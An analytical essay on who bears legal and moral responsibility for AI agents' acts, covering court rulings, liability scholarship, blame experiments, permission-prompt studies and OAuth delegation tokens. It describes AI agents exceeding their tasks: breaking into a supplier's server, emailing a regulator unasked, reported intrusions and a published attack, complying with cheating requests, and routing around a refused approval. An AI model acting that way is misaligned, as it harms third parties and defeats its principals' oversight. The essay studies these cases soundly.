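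An executive order of June 2026 directs the Department of Justice to prioritise cases of AI-enabled hacking. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that these include the use of AI agents to obtain data for a criminal or unlawful purpose. That wording fits someone who sends an agent to steal data, but not a purchasing manager who asked only for cheaper boxes and whose agent stole data to find them.

### Who accessed Amazon's computers?

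The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit came close to this problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, decided on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Comet did not send the identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but stays kept the order from taking effect.

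The deciding question in the appeal was who had accessed Amazon's computers, and the answer depended on how the software worked. According to the National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the Assistant takes screenshots in the browser on the user's own computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, but Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

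The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges took that to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help. They therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win on this ground and lifted the order. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They were concerned, in part, that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

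The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users, since under it they are the ones who accessed the site. Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service. Goldman also thinks the opinion invites courts to examine how much a provider does for its users, and that at some undefined point the provider becomes the one who acts.

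The decision concerned a user who had told the Assistant to visit Amazon. The judges observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs a user's direction (passage reproduced on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). No user had directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), published the day after the ruling, Mike Masnick discussed who is liable when such a system hacks someone while running on its own.

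If software is only a tool, then perhaps the packaging firm accessed its old supplier's server, just as Comet's users accessed Amazon's computers. But the access must also be intentional. A Comet user who asks for a product on Amazon intends to visit Amazon, while the packaging manager never intended to enter the supplier's server. Treating the software as her tool explains how it could carry out her intentions, but doesn't make this access intentional.

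Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", Stockopedia reports. The court did not have to answer because it decided the case on access. The issue may return in a lawsuit against OpenAI by the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. The suit relies on the California statute that Amazon used and argues that OpenAI cannot escape the consequences by saying that an AI did it.

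### How scholars would fill the gap

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), accept that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. They argue that courts should hold the people who design and use these systems to objective standards, and that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with software. A court might require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that an actor intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

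Under this approach, a court would ask what the packaging firm would owe if a clerk had written the complaint. If a careful firm would have checked a clerk's letter to a regulator, the packaging firm should have checked the AI agent's letter too. The court could also follow Mance in *Quoine* and ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the supplier's email. This works well for compensation but is less comfortable for crimes that carry prison sentences, because the court may presume an intention that nobody had.

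Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, would let courts construct an intention where a legal rule needs one. A law firm's article on Mondaq sets out their white paper. They call AI systems phantom agents, because such systems affect people's rights but cannot bear responsibility. A court could treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to a person or company, without deciding whether the software has a mind. Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

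- autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a human directed and what the system did
- goal persistence, or whether it kept pushing towards an objective across obstacles
- inducement of reliance, or whether its makers designed it to earn trust or emotional engagement
- opacity, or how far anybody can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- deployment context, such as a high-risk setting or vulnerable users

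The first factor applies strongly to the complaint, since reporting a supplier is far removed from cutting packaging costs. The rest are weaker. The agent sent one letter and had no obstacles to overcome, its job was not to win people's trust, and buying boxes is not a high-risk activity. Opacity depends on what the firm logged.

Under the first factor, an AI agent's conduct looks more intentional the further it strays from its instructions, but there is also less reason to think that the firm shared the intention. Since the conduct is never attributed to the software itself on this account, a court would still need a separate reason to choose the firm over the developer.

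Yao's framework is better suited to finding where things went wrong. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, for whom intentions are parts of plans. An intention to catch the 8 p.m. train rules out a concert across town at the same hour and guides smaller decisions about when to leave. Yao uses the theory to ask where a recorded run departed from the undertaking the user authorised, without claiming that AI agents have such commitments.

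The AI agent was supposed to be comparing offers, but it started a letter of complaint to the regulator without asking anyone. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require developers, among other things, to build software that checks its constraints and confirms its steps while it is running. The agent would have come much closer to meeting that standard if it had asked the manager whether to report the figures.

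The firm's choices still matter under this framework, because Yao classifies each stage of a run separately. He discusses a similar incident from February 2026, in which a coding agent reportedly published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Its operator had let it write blog posts without review. Yao treats that delegation as a stage of joint planning, whatever happened later. A court could hold the packaging firm responsible for granting unrestricted email access, even if the court classed the letter as drift.

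Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would avoid the question of intent by borrowing from medieval English animal law. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their scheme, which sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They call low-risk systems with an owner Pomeranians, and dangerous ones with an owner, which need closer regulation, pit bulls. Low-risk systems that nobody owns, such as an open-source model that thousands of people have modified, are foxes, and dangerous systems that nobody owns are wolves.

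The packaging agent has a known owner and a routine job, so it is probably a Pomeranian, though its power to sign contracts might make it a larger dog. Either way, the firm is liable for the harm, and nobody has to establish what the agent intended. The comparison is less helpful for dividing the loss between the firm and the developer, because a developer may keep shaping an agent's behaviour after selling it, while a breeder usually does not do so with a dog. For agents classed as wolves, Weinstock suggests treating the agent somewhat like a corporation, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims.

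### Statutes, bills and contract terms

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not defend a civil action on the ground that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Assembly Bill 316, signed on 13 October 2025, added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others share the fault, and the statute does not create strict liability.

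A Californian packaging firm therefore could not defend itself by showing that the AI agent thought of the complaint on its own. It could still argue that no careful firm would have expected such a letter. Both arguments would rely on much the same evidence, namely the manager's instruction, the access she gave and the log. Courts will have to decide how much of the first argument a defendant may reintroduce as an argument about foreseeability.

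US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would address hacking cases where intent is missing by setting a lower requirement. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the CFAA would apply to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew or had reason to know that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block offenders.

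That description leaves it unclear whose recklessness counts. If the software itself has to be reckless, courts would again have to look for a state of mind in it. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley had earlier said that users would be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which suggests that the user's recklessness counts. On that reading, the packaging firm could be liable for the break-in if it knew of a serious risk that its agent would use stray passwords but ran it anyway. The bill would not affect the complaint, because writing to a regulator isn't hacking.

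The bill was still pending when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) described AI guardrails as an opportunity for the Democrats who take control of Congress in January, but also reported President Trump's hostility to anything that might hinder the industry. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes before early January 2027.

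Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The old packaging supplier never agreed to those terms, so they do not stop it from suing the developer. But if the firm pays the supplier, it may struggle to recover the money from the developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill on the liability of developers and deployers, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", so its drafters apparently had terms like these in mind.

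### Should anyone pay for what nobody could foresee?

The case for barring the autonomy defence rests on incentives. The companies that train and run AI agents can test them, restrict their access and switch them off. Hawley told a Senate hearing on 30 September that developers would train more carefully if they knew they would be liable. A company that could blame its software might also choose an AI agent over an employee just to reduce its liability.

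The main objection is that people may have to answer for acts they could not have foreseen. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the same hearing that AI agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Yao warns that unpredictable liability could discourage innovation or drive developers to friendlier jurisdictions. He is equally worried that victims will get nothing if courts cannot divide the fault.

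This objection has little force against California's statute, which lets defendants argue that the harm was unforeseeable. It applies more to rules that would make a company pay regardless of fault. The Business Times column adds that under such rules a company that tested its agent thoroughly would face the same liability as one that did not, and so would lose its incentive to test. That seems overstated, because a company that tests well should cause fewer accidents and so pay less often, even if it pays in full each time. The incentive would disappear only if testing prevented little harm, or if an insurer charged careful and careless companies the same premium.

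At a Congressional Internet Caucus panel in October 2026, speakers discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear power. Keith reports that experts noted AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

A deployer can also prevent a particular act without foreseeing it. The packaging firm could have blocked email to everyone except suppliers without imagining a complaint about recycled content. That is a fairly good reason for the firm, rather than the old supplier, to bear the loss.

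It is a much weaker reason for criminal punishment. The October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its AI agent did something unlawful, though it noted that some statutes require only recklessness. If the packaging manager knew that the agent had used stray passwords before and left it running, a prosecutor could reasonably call her reckless. If she had no reason to expect the break-in, a conviction would punish her for a choice she did not make.

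## Does setting the goal or approving a step make a person the author?

The purchasing manager set the 10% target that started the AI agent working, and if the agent asked permission before a step, she may have clicked "Allow". Someone could cite either as a reason to call her the author of the complaint to the regulator and the entry into the old supplier's server, though she did not choose either action.

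### Who caused the bank hack?

Carro and Lagnado tested how ordinary people judge someone who only sets the goal. They recruited participants online in Britain and the United States and gave them a short story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. In the basic version, a user has asked the system to "generate money quickly", and the system chooses hacking on its own. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the user and the AI had each caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the loss.

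Fifty people read the basic version and rated the AI 80.4 as a cause, on average, and Brown 42.2. A second study, with just over 50 people in each of three groups, varied who chose the goal and the means. Three more studies, with about 80 people in each group, swapped the human and the AI, added the developer, and split the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The table gives the average causal ratings from the last four studies.

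| Version of the story | Human user | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses goal and means | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| User chooses goal, AI chooses means | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| AI chooses goal and means | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| Swapped: AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| Swapped: AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 92.7 | 27.4 | |
| With developer: user chooses goal and means | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
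| With developer: AI chooses means | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| AI split in two: user chooses goal and means | 88.7 | model 51.8, tool 56.7 | |
| AI split in two: AI chooses means | 25.0 | model 68.7, tool 78.4 | |

In the second study, whoever chose hacking received the higher rating. Blame followed the same pattern, with Brown's at about 87 when he ordered the hack and about 50 when he asked only for money. This fits the idea of the originator, since asking for money does not determine that anyone will rob a bank.

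It made almost no difference whether the AI also picked the goal. In the version where it did, Brown requests nothing. He tells the system that he has political projects and wants to fund a campaign, and the system concludes that money would bring influence. Participants still gave him 48 as a cause and 49 for blame. They may have read his remark as a hint, or they may assign a good share of any AI system's conduct to the person using it. If they do that even when told that the AI acted on its own goal, people who see only the user's name on an act are unlikely to assign the user a smaller share.

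The swapped versions suggest that people judge a human more harshly than software in the same role. People rated a human who made the vague request for money at 50.9 and an AI that made it at 27.4. When the AI ordered a human to hack the bank, they rated the human at 84.4, presumably because he could have refused.

Adding the developer to the story seems to reduce the responsibility people assign to the user. In the version where the AI chooses the means, the developer has skipped security tests and Brown goes grocery shopping while the system runs. His rating was 38.1, against 50.9 in the second study, even though leaving the system unattended hardly counts in his favour. It fell to 25.0 when the AI was split into two parts. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over all the parties in the story. However, the second study's story mentions Brown's political campaign,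 and the later ones do not. The first study also left out the campaign, and his rating there was only 42.2, so the developer's presence may account for only about four points of the drop.

All these stories state as fact who decided what, and the basic version says the AI "took the initiative". A supplier or regulator who gets a letter from a firm's AI agent isn't told who decided, so the ratings show how people divide causation once they know who chose, not whether they would find out. A bank robbery is also an unusual case, and people may judge a routine purchase differently. Carro and Lagnado add that what people say about a story may not match what they do in a real dispute, and that the results may not hold outside the two rich countries studied.

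### Wanting what one does not say

In the stories, Brown asks for money and clearly does not ask for a crime. A real principal, though, may keep her instruction vague because she hopes the software will do something she would rather not request.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which lying pays. Each of 597 participants saw ten die rolls, and the reported numbers determined the pay, from one cent for a one up to six cents for a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to instruct a simple program to report for them, in one of three ways:

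- writing a rule for every number, such as what to report after a two
- training the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports, of which one was honest
- setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who used training examples and 15% of those who set the dial. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone avoid spelling out the lie, which they would have to do if they wrote a rule to report a two as a six.

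The figure for the dial needs careful reading because only one of the seven settings, full accuracy, counted as honest. A person who left the dial near the middle counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

People mostly instruct AI agents in writing, and the effect was milder with written instructions. When 390 participants wrote their own instructions for the die game, they classed about 25% of the instructions as asking for some cheating, while outside raters classed 40% that way. Participants did not clearly ask machines for more cheating than they asked of human helpers.

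But human helpers carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the die game and a similar game about tax, while four language models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a clerk who refuses to act on a hint forces the boss either to say what she wants or to drop it, and she doesn't have to do either if software acts on the hint.

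A principal can want wrongdoing without asking for it. If she picks a goal because she expects the AI agent to reach it by cheating, she has chosen the cheating as well as the goal. She is then at least a joint originator, even though the agent worked out the details. Saying that the agent acted on its own would hide her part in it.

This inference is unusually safe in the die game. There is no honest way to earn more from a die roll, so "maximize profit" can only mean misreporting. But there are dozens of honest ways to cut packaging costs, and a manager who asks for a 10% reduction has probably not pictured any particular one.

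Showing that she wanted the wrongdoing would require further evidence, for example that she knew the agent had cheated before, removed a limit she usually set, or picked the agent for its record. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent based on its past die reports, and people preferred the dishonest ones, human or machine. None of this fits the complaint about recycled content, which brought the manager no closer to her target.

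### What makes an approval count

An approval is closer to the act than a goal is, because it concerns a particular step. Unlike ratification, it comes before the step, while the person can still prevent it. The act becomes her own only if she knows what the step does, has a real chance to refuse it, and the request for approval is specific enough to cover what then happens.

Davidson's example of the light switch and the burglar shows why knowledge matters. A person who approves a command approves it only under the description she understands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises running whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analyses.

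Some products show even less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of Manus, another AI agent, display "Allow this action?" without any context, so the user is more or less guessing. Showing the raw command helps a programmer but typically not a purchasing manager. She needs to know the consequences that could change her answer, such as a letter reaching a regulator in the firm's name, but she doesn't need to follow the code.

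A person has a real chance to refuse an act only if refusing stops it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports on an interviewee who turned down several requests. The agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Such agents normally look for alternatives when something blocks them. The study also warns that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. An employee with 20 prompts to clear before a deadline is free to refuse any of them, but each refusal takes time she may not have.

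Specificity matters because people can easily confuse permission to use a tool with approval of what the agent does with it. The packaging agent has permission to send email, but that does not mean anyone approved an email to the regulator. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes the same difference in coding, where an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task. Each time somebody clicks "always allow", the agent can take more actions that nobody has specifically approved.

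People are held to leases and terms of service they accept without reading. A tenant is answerable for a lease because the landlord relied on the signature and cannot know whether the tenant read every page. This doesn't show that the tenant chose the terms on the unread pages, so it doesn't show that these conditions for authorship are too strict.

### How closely do people look?

Many approvals of AI agents' steps probably fall short of these conditions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code is consistent with approval fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so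 they don't agree to everything.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than on their own projects and may have cared less. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a poor result for human review, since it was promoting an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which normally makes people more careful.

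Developers also report approving actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed a non-representative sample of 203 developers, and 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven kinds of action. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

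Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often let some kind of action through without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. A person can therefore know every line of the finished code but have little idea which files the agent opened or whom it contacted while writing it. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

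People may also review the code itself less strictly over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part, and written comments became fewer and shorter. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would make the extra approvals reasonable, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

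Even at the end, these reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, far below 97%. The difference probably has much to do with what people see when they are asked to approve something. A plan or a block of changed code gives a reviewer something to disagree with. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the changed lines were also less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without close review. Approving a plan is therefore better evidence of authorship than approving a string of commands, but only for the steps in the plan.

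### One manager, three approvals

Suppose the packaging agent cannot sign contracts. It compares six offers and gives the manager a contract with the supplier it ranks highest. She reads the terms, checks the price against her budget and signs. She knows what her signature does, she could send the contract back, and the document covers exactly what the firm is agreeing to. Signing is her act on the firm's behalf, whether software or a junior buyer drafted every clause.

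Part of the choice may still be the agent's. If she saw only one offer, she chose between this supplier and no deal, while the agent had already chosen this supplier over five others. If someone later asked her why the firm passed over a cheaper rival, she could only answer that the software ranked it lower and she had not looked. If she compared all six offers herself, the choice among suppliers is hers too.

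Suppose the agent can do anything the manager approves. It sends her 80 requests in an eight-hour day while she does other work. She clicks "Allow" every time, including on request 63, which is to email the regulator about the old supplier. On Hobbes's view, she has a fair claim to be the author, since she gave permission and nobody deceived or forced her, but on the deliberation view she is not the author, because she never considered whether to complain.

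How far she answers for the letter depends largely on what request 63 showed her. If it displayed the recipient and the text, she could have read them and didn't. She then answers for the letter like a person who signs a lease unread, and the firm could hardly call it unauthorised. If the request said only "Allow use of email?", it looked like the harmless ones she had already granted, and approving it did not amount to approving a complaint. In both cases the agent originated the letter. If the log records only "approved", a reader can't distinguish her click from her careful signature on the contract.

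The firm also shares responsibility for the approval. A firm that relies on one busy person to check 80 requests should expect some bad ones to get through, because in Anthropic's test only about 5% of testers caught a plainly dangerous command after that many prompts. This also happens in ordinary use. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. An AI model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are not typical.

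In the last case, the manager gave her permission months ago. The agent was writing to a supplier about delivery dates and asked to use the firm's email account, and she clicked "always allow". Today it sends the complaint to the regulator without asking. She doesn't know about the complaint and has no chance to refuse it, and she approved only the use of a tool. She is further from being its author than when she clicked through the 80 requests, although the firm may still have to answer for giving the agent such free use of its email.

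A standing permission can be enough when it describes the acts themselves. Suppose she had told the agent to reorder the usual boxes from the usual supplier whenever stock fell below 5,000, at no more than $900 per thousand. The next order is hers even if she is asleep when it goes out, because she decided what the firm would buy, from whom and when. The agent only had to detect that stock had fallen below 5,000.

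Many standing permissions for coding agents are much broader than that. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that did nearly the same by letting the agent run any program written in a language such as Python. People can also grant a standing permission by leaving a default setting unchanged. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second program checks each action and lets the safe ones through, so a user who never changed the setting has accepted this arrangement without approving any individual step.

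A permission can also become outdated. Since the manager clicked "always allow", the developer may have replaced the model behind the agent, and the firm may have connected the agent to the supplier files. She allowed an assistant that wrote about delivery dates to send email, and nobody has asked her whether an agent that reads suppliers' recycling figures may do the same.

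## Why do computer systems often record an agent's act as its user's?

When the packaging agent orders boxes from the new supplier, it uses access that the purchasing manager gave it, so the supplier's computer will often record that the manager placed the order. This can happen without any deception, because online services recognise their users by methods that date from a time when software mostly passed on what people typed and clicked.

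### How a service knows who is calling

A website receives each request separately, so every request must carry something that links it to an account. Services mostly rely on these:

- a password, which shows at login that the caller knows the account's secret
- a session, which saves the user from logging in again for every page (after the login, the server gives the browser a long random string, and the browser sends it back with each request)
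- an API key, a long secret string that lets a program call the service without going through a login page
- an access token, a temporary credential that often allows only certain actions

Checking a credential shows that the caller has it, but not who or what the caller is. A program can present a bearer token, a common kind of access token, without further proof that it is entitled to use the token, as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues explain in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. Some tokens also require the caller to prove that it holds a particular secret key. This protects against token theft, but it identifies an AI agent only if the agent has its own key.

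Suppose the manager logs in to the supplier's ordering site at 9:00 and lets the AI agent use her browser. At 9:14 it orders 20,000 boxes. The supplier's log records the time, her account and the order, just as it would if she had placed the order herself. If she confirmed her login with a code from her phone, the supplier has strong evidence that she was there at 9:00, but not that she placed the order at 9:14.

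The site may have other clues that software is acting, such as ten page requests in two seconds or a connection from a data centre. An agent that runs in the user's own browser gives fewer of these clues. Perplexity's Assistant worked this way, so Amazon received its requests from customers' computers, under the customers' logins.

When a program uses an API key, the log shows the account or project the key belongs to. If the AI agent shares a key with the firm's stock-control program, the supplier can't tell which of them placed an order. Similarly, the regulator's mail server can check that the complaint about the old supplier came from the firm's mail system, but not who wrote it or whether a person wrote it at all.

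This design was reasonable when engineers chose it. A browser is also a program, and a log doesn't need to record that the browser bought the boxes. Leaving the software out matches the American rule on electronic contracts, which treats a program as the tool of the person who uses it. The record is accurate as long as the program does what the user directs, but if the program picks the supplier, the record doesn't show that the program made that choice.

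### Impersonation and delegation

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program use someone's account without knowing their password. The user approves the access, an authorisation server issues a token to the program, and the program presents the token to the service. RFC 8693, an internet standard by Jones and colleagues, lets a program exchange one token for another, for instance when a service has to call a second service for the same user. It distinguishes two ways one party can use another's rights.

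Under impersonation, the acting party gets some or all of the user's rights and is "indistinguishable" from the user wherever those rights apply. The term doesn't imply fraud, since the server that issues the token may be able to distinguish the two, but the token's recipient can't. Under delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both it and the user.

The result depends partly on what the program sends to the authorisation server. It must send a subject token, which represents the user, and may also send an actor token, which represents the party that will act. Without the actor token, it can only get an impersonation token. If it sends both, it can get a token that names both parties, but the server may still issue an impersonation token. An AI agent can therefore be missing from the record just because a developer left out an optional field.

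The example below is an impersonation token for the packaging agent. It is in a common format called a JSON Web Token, a short list of labelled entries signed by the issuing server (signature not shown).

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "scope": "quotes orders",
  "sub": "manager@firm.example"
}
```

The "iss" entry identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" identifies the system that should accept it. The "exp" entry gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 10:00 GMT on 1 December 2026. The "scope" entry allows the token's holder to ask for quotes and place orders. The subject, "sub", is the person whose rights the holder is using.

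The delegation token has one more entry, "act", which names the actor:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.firm.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "exp": 1796119200,
  "scope": "quotes orders",
  "sub": "manager@firm.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "purchasing-agent@firm.example"
  }
}
```

If the supplier's system trusts the firm's login server, it can determine from either token that the holder may order boxes with the manager's rights. With the impersonation token, it will log that she ordered them. With the delegation token, it can log that the purchasing agent ordered them for her. Both tokens correctly show that she authorised the order, but the impersonation token also makes her appear to have executed it. Neither token shows who originated the order.

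With the extra entry, the supplier could accept orders of any size from the manager but ask for a person's confirmation when the AI agent orders more than $50,000 of goods. The firm could also write its own spending limit into "scope", if the supplier's system has a code for that. The supplier could then no longer say it hadn't known about the limit.

But a delegation token does not guarantee a good record. In the standard's own example, the actor is "admin@example.com", which could belong to a human assistant. A system that doesn't support the "act" entry will normally ignore it and log the order under the manager's name. A firm may also have decent reasons to prefer impersonation. The supplier's system may accept only user accounts, or the firm may not want outsiders to know how it runs its purchasing. Jones and colleagues recommend putting no more information in a token than necessary.

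Access tokens often also include a "client_id", which identifies the registered program that obtained the token. Many systems use it to infer who is acting. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that this inference fails when several AI agents share one registration, when a request passes through other services, or when it crosses from one organisation to another. The packaging agent's orders always go from the firm to a supplier, so the last case applies to all of them.

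### When one agent hands work to another

Now the purchasing agent passes the delivery arrangements to a second AI agent, which a freight broker runs. The broker's agent needs a token for the supplier's system. An authorisation server checks the purchasing agent's token and the second agent's credential, then issues a new token that includes these entries:

```
{
  "sub": "manager@firm.example",
  "act": {
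    "sub": "delivery-agent@broker.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent@firm.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the delivery agent, which is making the current request, and the inner one identifies the purchasing agent, which acted before it. If the delivery agent passed the job to a third agent, the server would nest these two inside another "act". The manager remains the subject throughout, even if she has never heard of the broker.

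Under RFC 8693, the supplier's system must base its decision only on the main entries and the current actor. The inner entries are for information, and can later help someone find out how the delivery agent came to book a lorry in the manager's name.

They are weak evidence for that purpose, because the authorisation server writes the whole list. The server's signature proves that it issued the token with the purchasing agent's name inside, but not that the agent handed over any work. McGuinness notes that a server may copy the earlier names from the previous token's issuer without checking each handover. In a companion draft, *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (2026), he points out that a dishonest or compromised server could name an actor that never took part.

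The list of names also omits what each agent asked the next to do. If the purchasing agent asked only for possible delivery dates and the delivery agent booked a lorry anyway, the token looks the same as if the purchasing agent had asked for the booking. The firm and the broker would each want to know which agent departed from its task, but they can't tell from the list.

### Proposals for a fuller record

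Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would add more information to these credentials. An early one, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) by Tobin South and colleagues, builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related login standard. It uses three linked credentials. One identifies the user, another identifies the AI agent, and the third, a delegation token, records that the user has authorised the agent and within what limits. A service that checks all three can link the agent to the user and still tell the two apart.

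McGuinness's actor profile is narrower. It keeps the "act" entry but adds a label for the type of actor, such as "ai_agent", so that the supplier need not guess from an email address. Each actor's name must also come with its namespace, because two firms could both have a "purchasing-agent". A server must refuse a request rather than shorten a long chain by dropping earlier actors. The profile leaves each organisation to decide whether a particular agent may act for a particular user.

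*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the missing limits and the missing signatures by proposing a record of each handover. The record can include the permitted actions and a plain-language summary. Permissions could narrow at each step but never widen. The server must sign each record, and the agent handing over the work should sign it too, so that neither could invent the handover alone or easily deny it afterwards. The server could also pause to ask the user for approval, for example when an agent delegates to a new agent for the first time or the work moves to another organisation.

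In his draft on signed proofs, McGuinness asks for a signature from the agent that receives the work. In the freight example, the delivery agent would sign to confirm that it was taking part and which system it meant to contact, while Liu and colleagues would have the purchasing agent sign. In either case, the token's recipient needs a reliable way to find each agent's public key. A server that invents an actor can leave out the proof, so signatures protect only recipients that reject tokens without one.

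*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) covers requests inside one organisation's systems, where a single request may pass through many programs. A short-lived token travels with the request. If a user started the task, "sub" names the user, "act" can name the agent, and neither changes along the way. A separate entry records which agent is working now and how many handovers there have been. If an agent starts the task in response to a schedule or event, "sub" normally names the agent and there is no "act".

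These entries depend on how the agent got its credential, which doesn't always show who chose the act. If the agent uses its own credentials to reorder boxes on a schedule, under the manager's standing instruction, the token may name no person, although she decided nearly everything about the order. If the agent emails the regulator during a task she started that morning, the token names her as the subject, although she knows nothing about the complaint. Raut's draft also has an "originator" field, but it identifies the agent that began the chain of calls, not whoever chose the act.

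*OAuth 2.0 Extension*, an expired draft, would have required the request for a user's approval to identify the specific AI agent. The agent would then have had to authenticate itself to get the token. The user's consent would have been more specific about who would act, but not about what the agent would do.

### How far the proposals have got

Individuals submitted all of these drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which is not a standard and expires within six months unless its author replaces it.

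| Proposal | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
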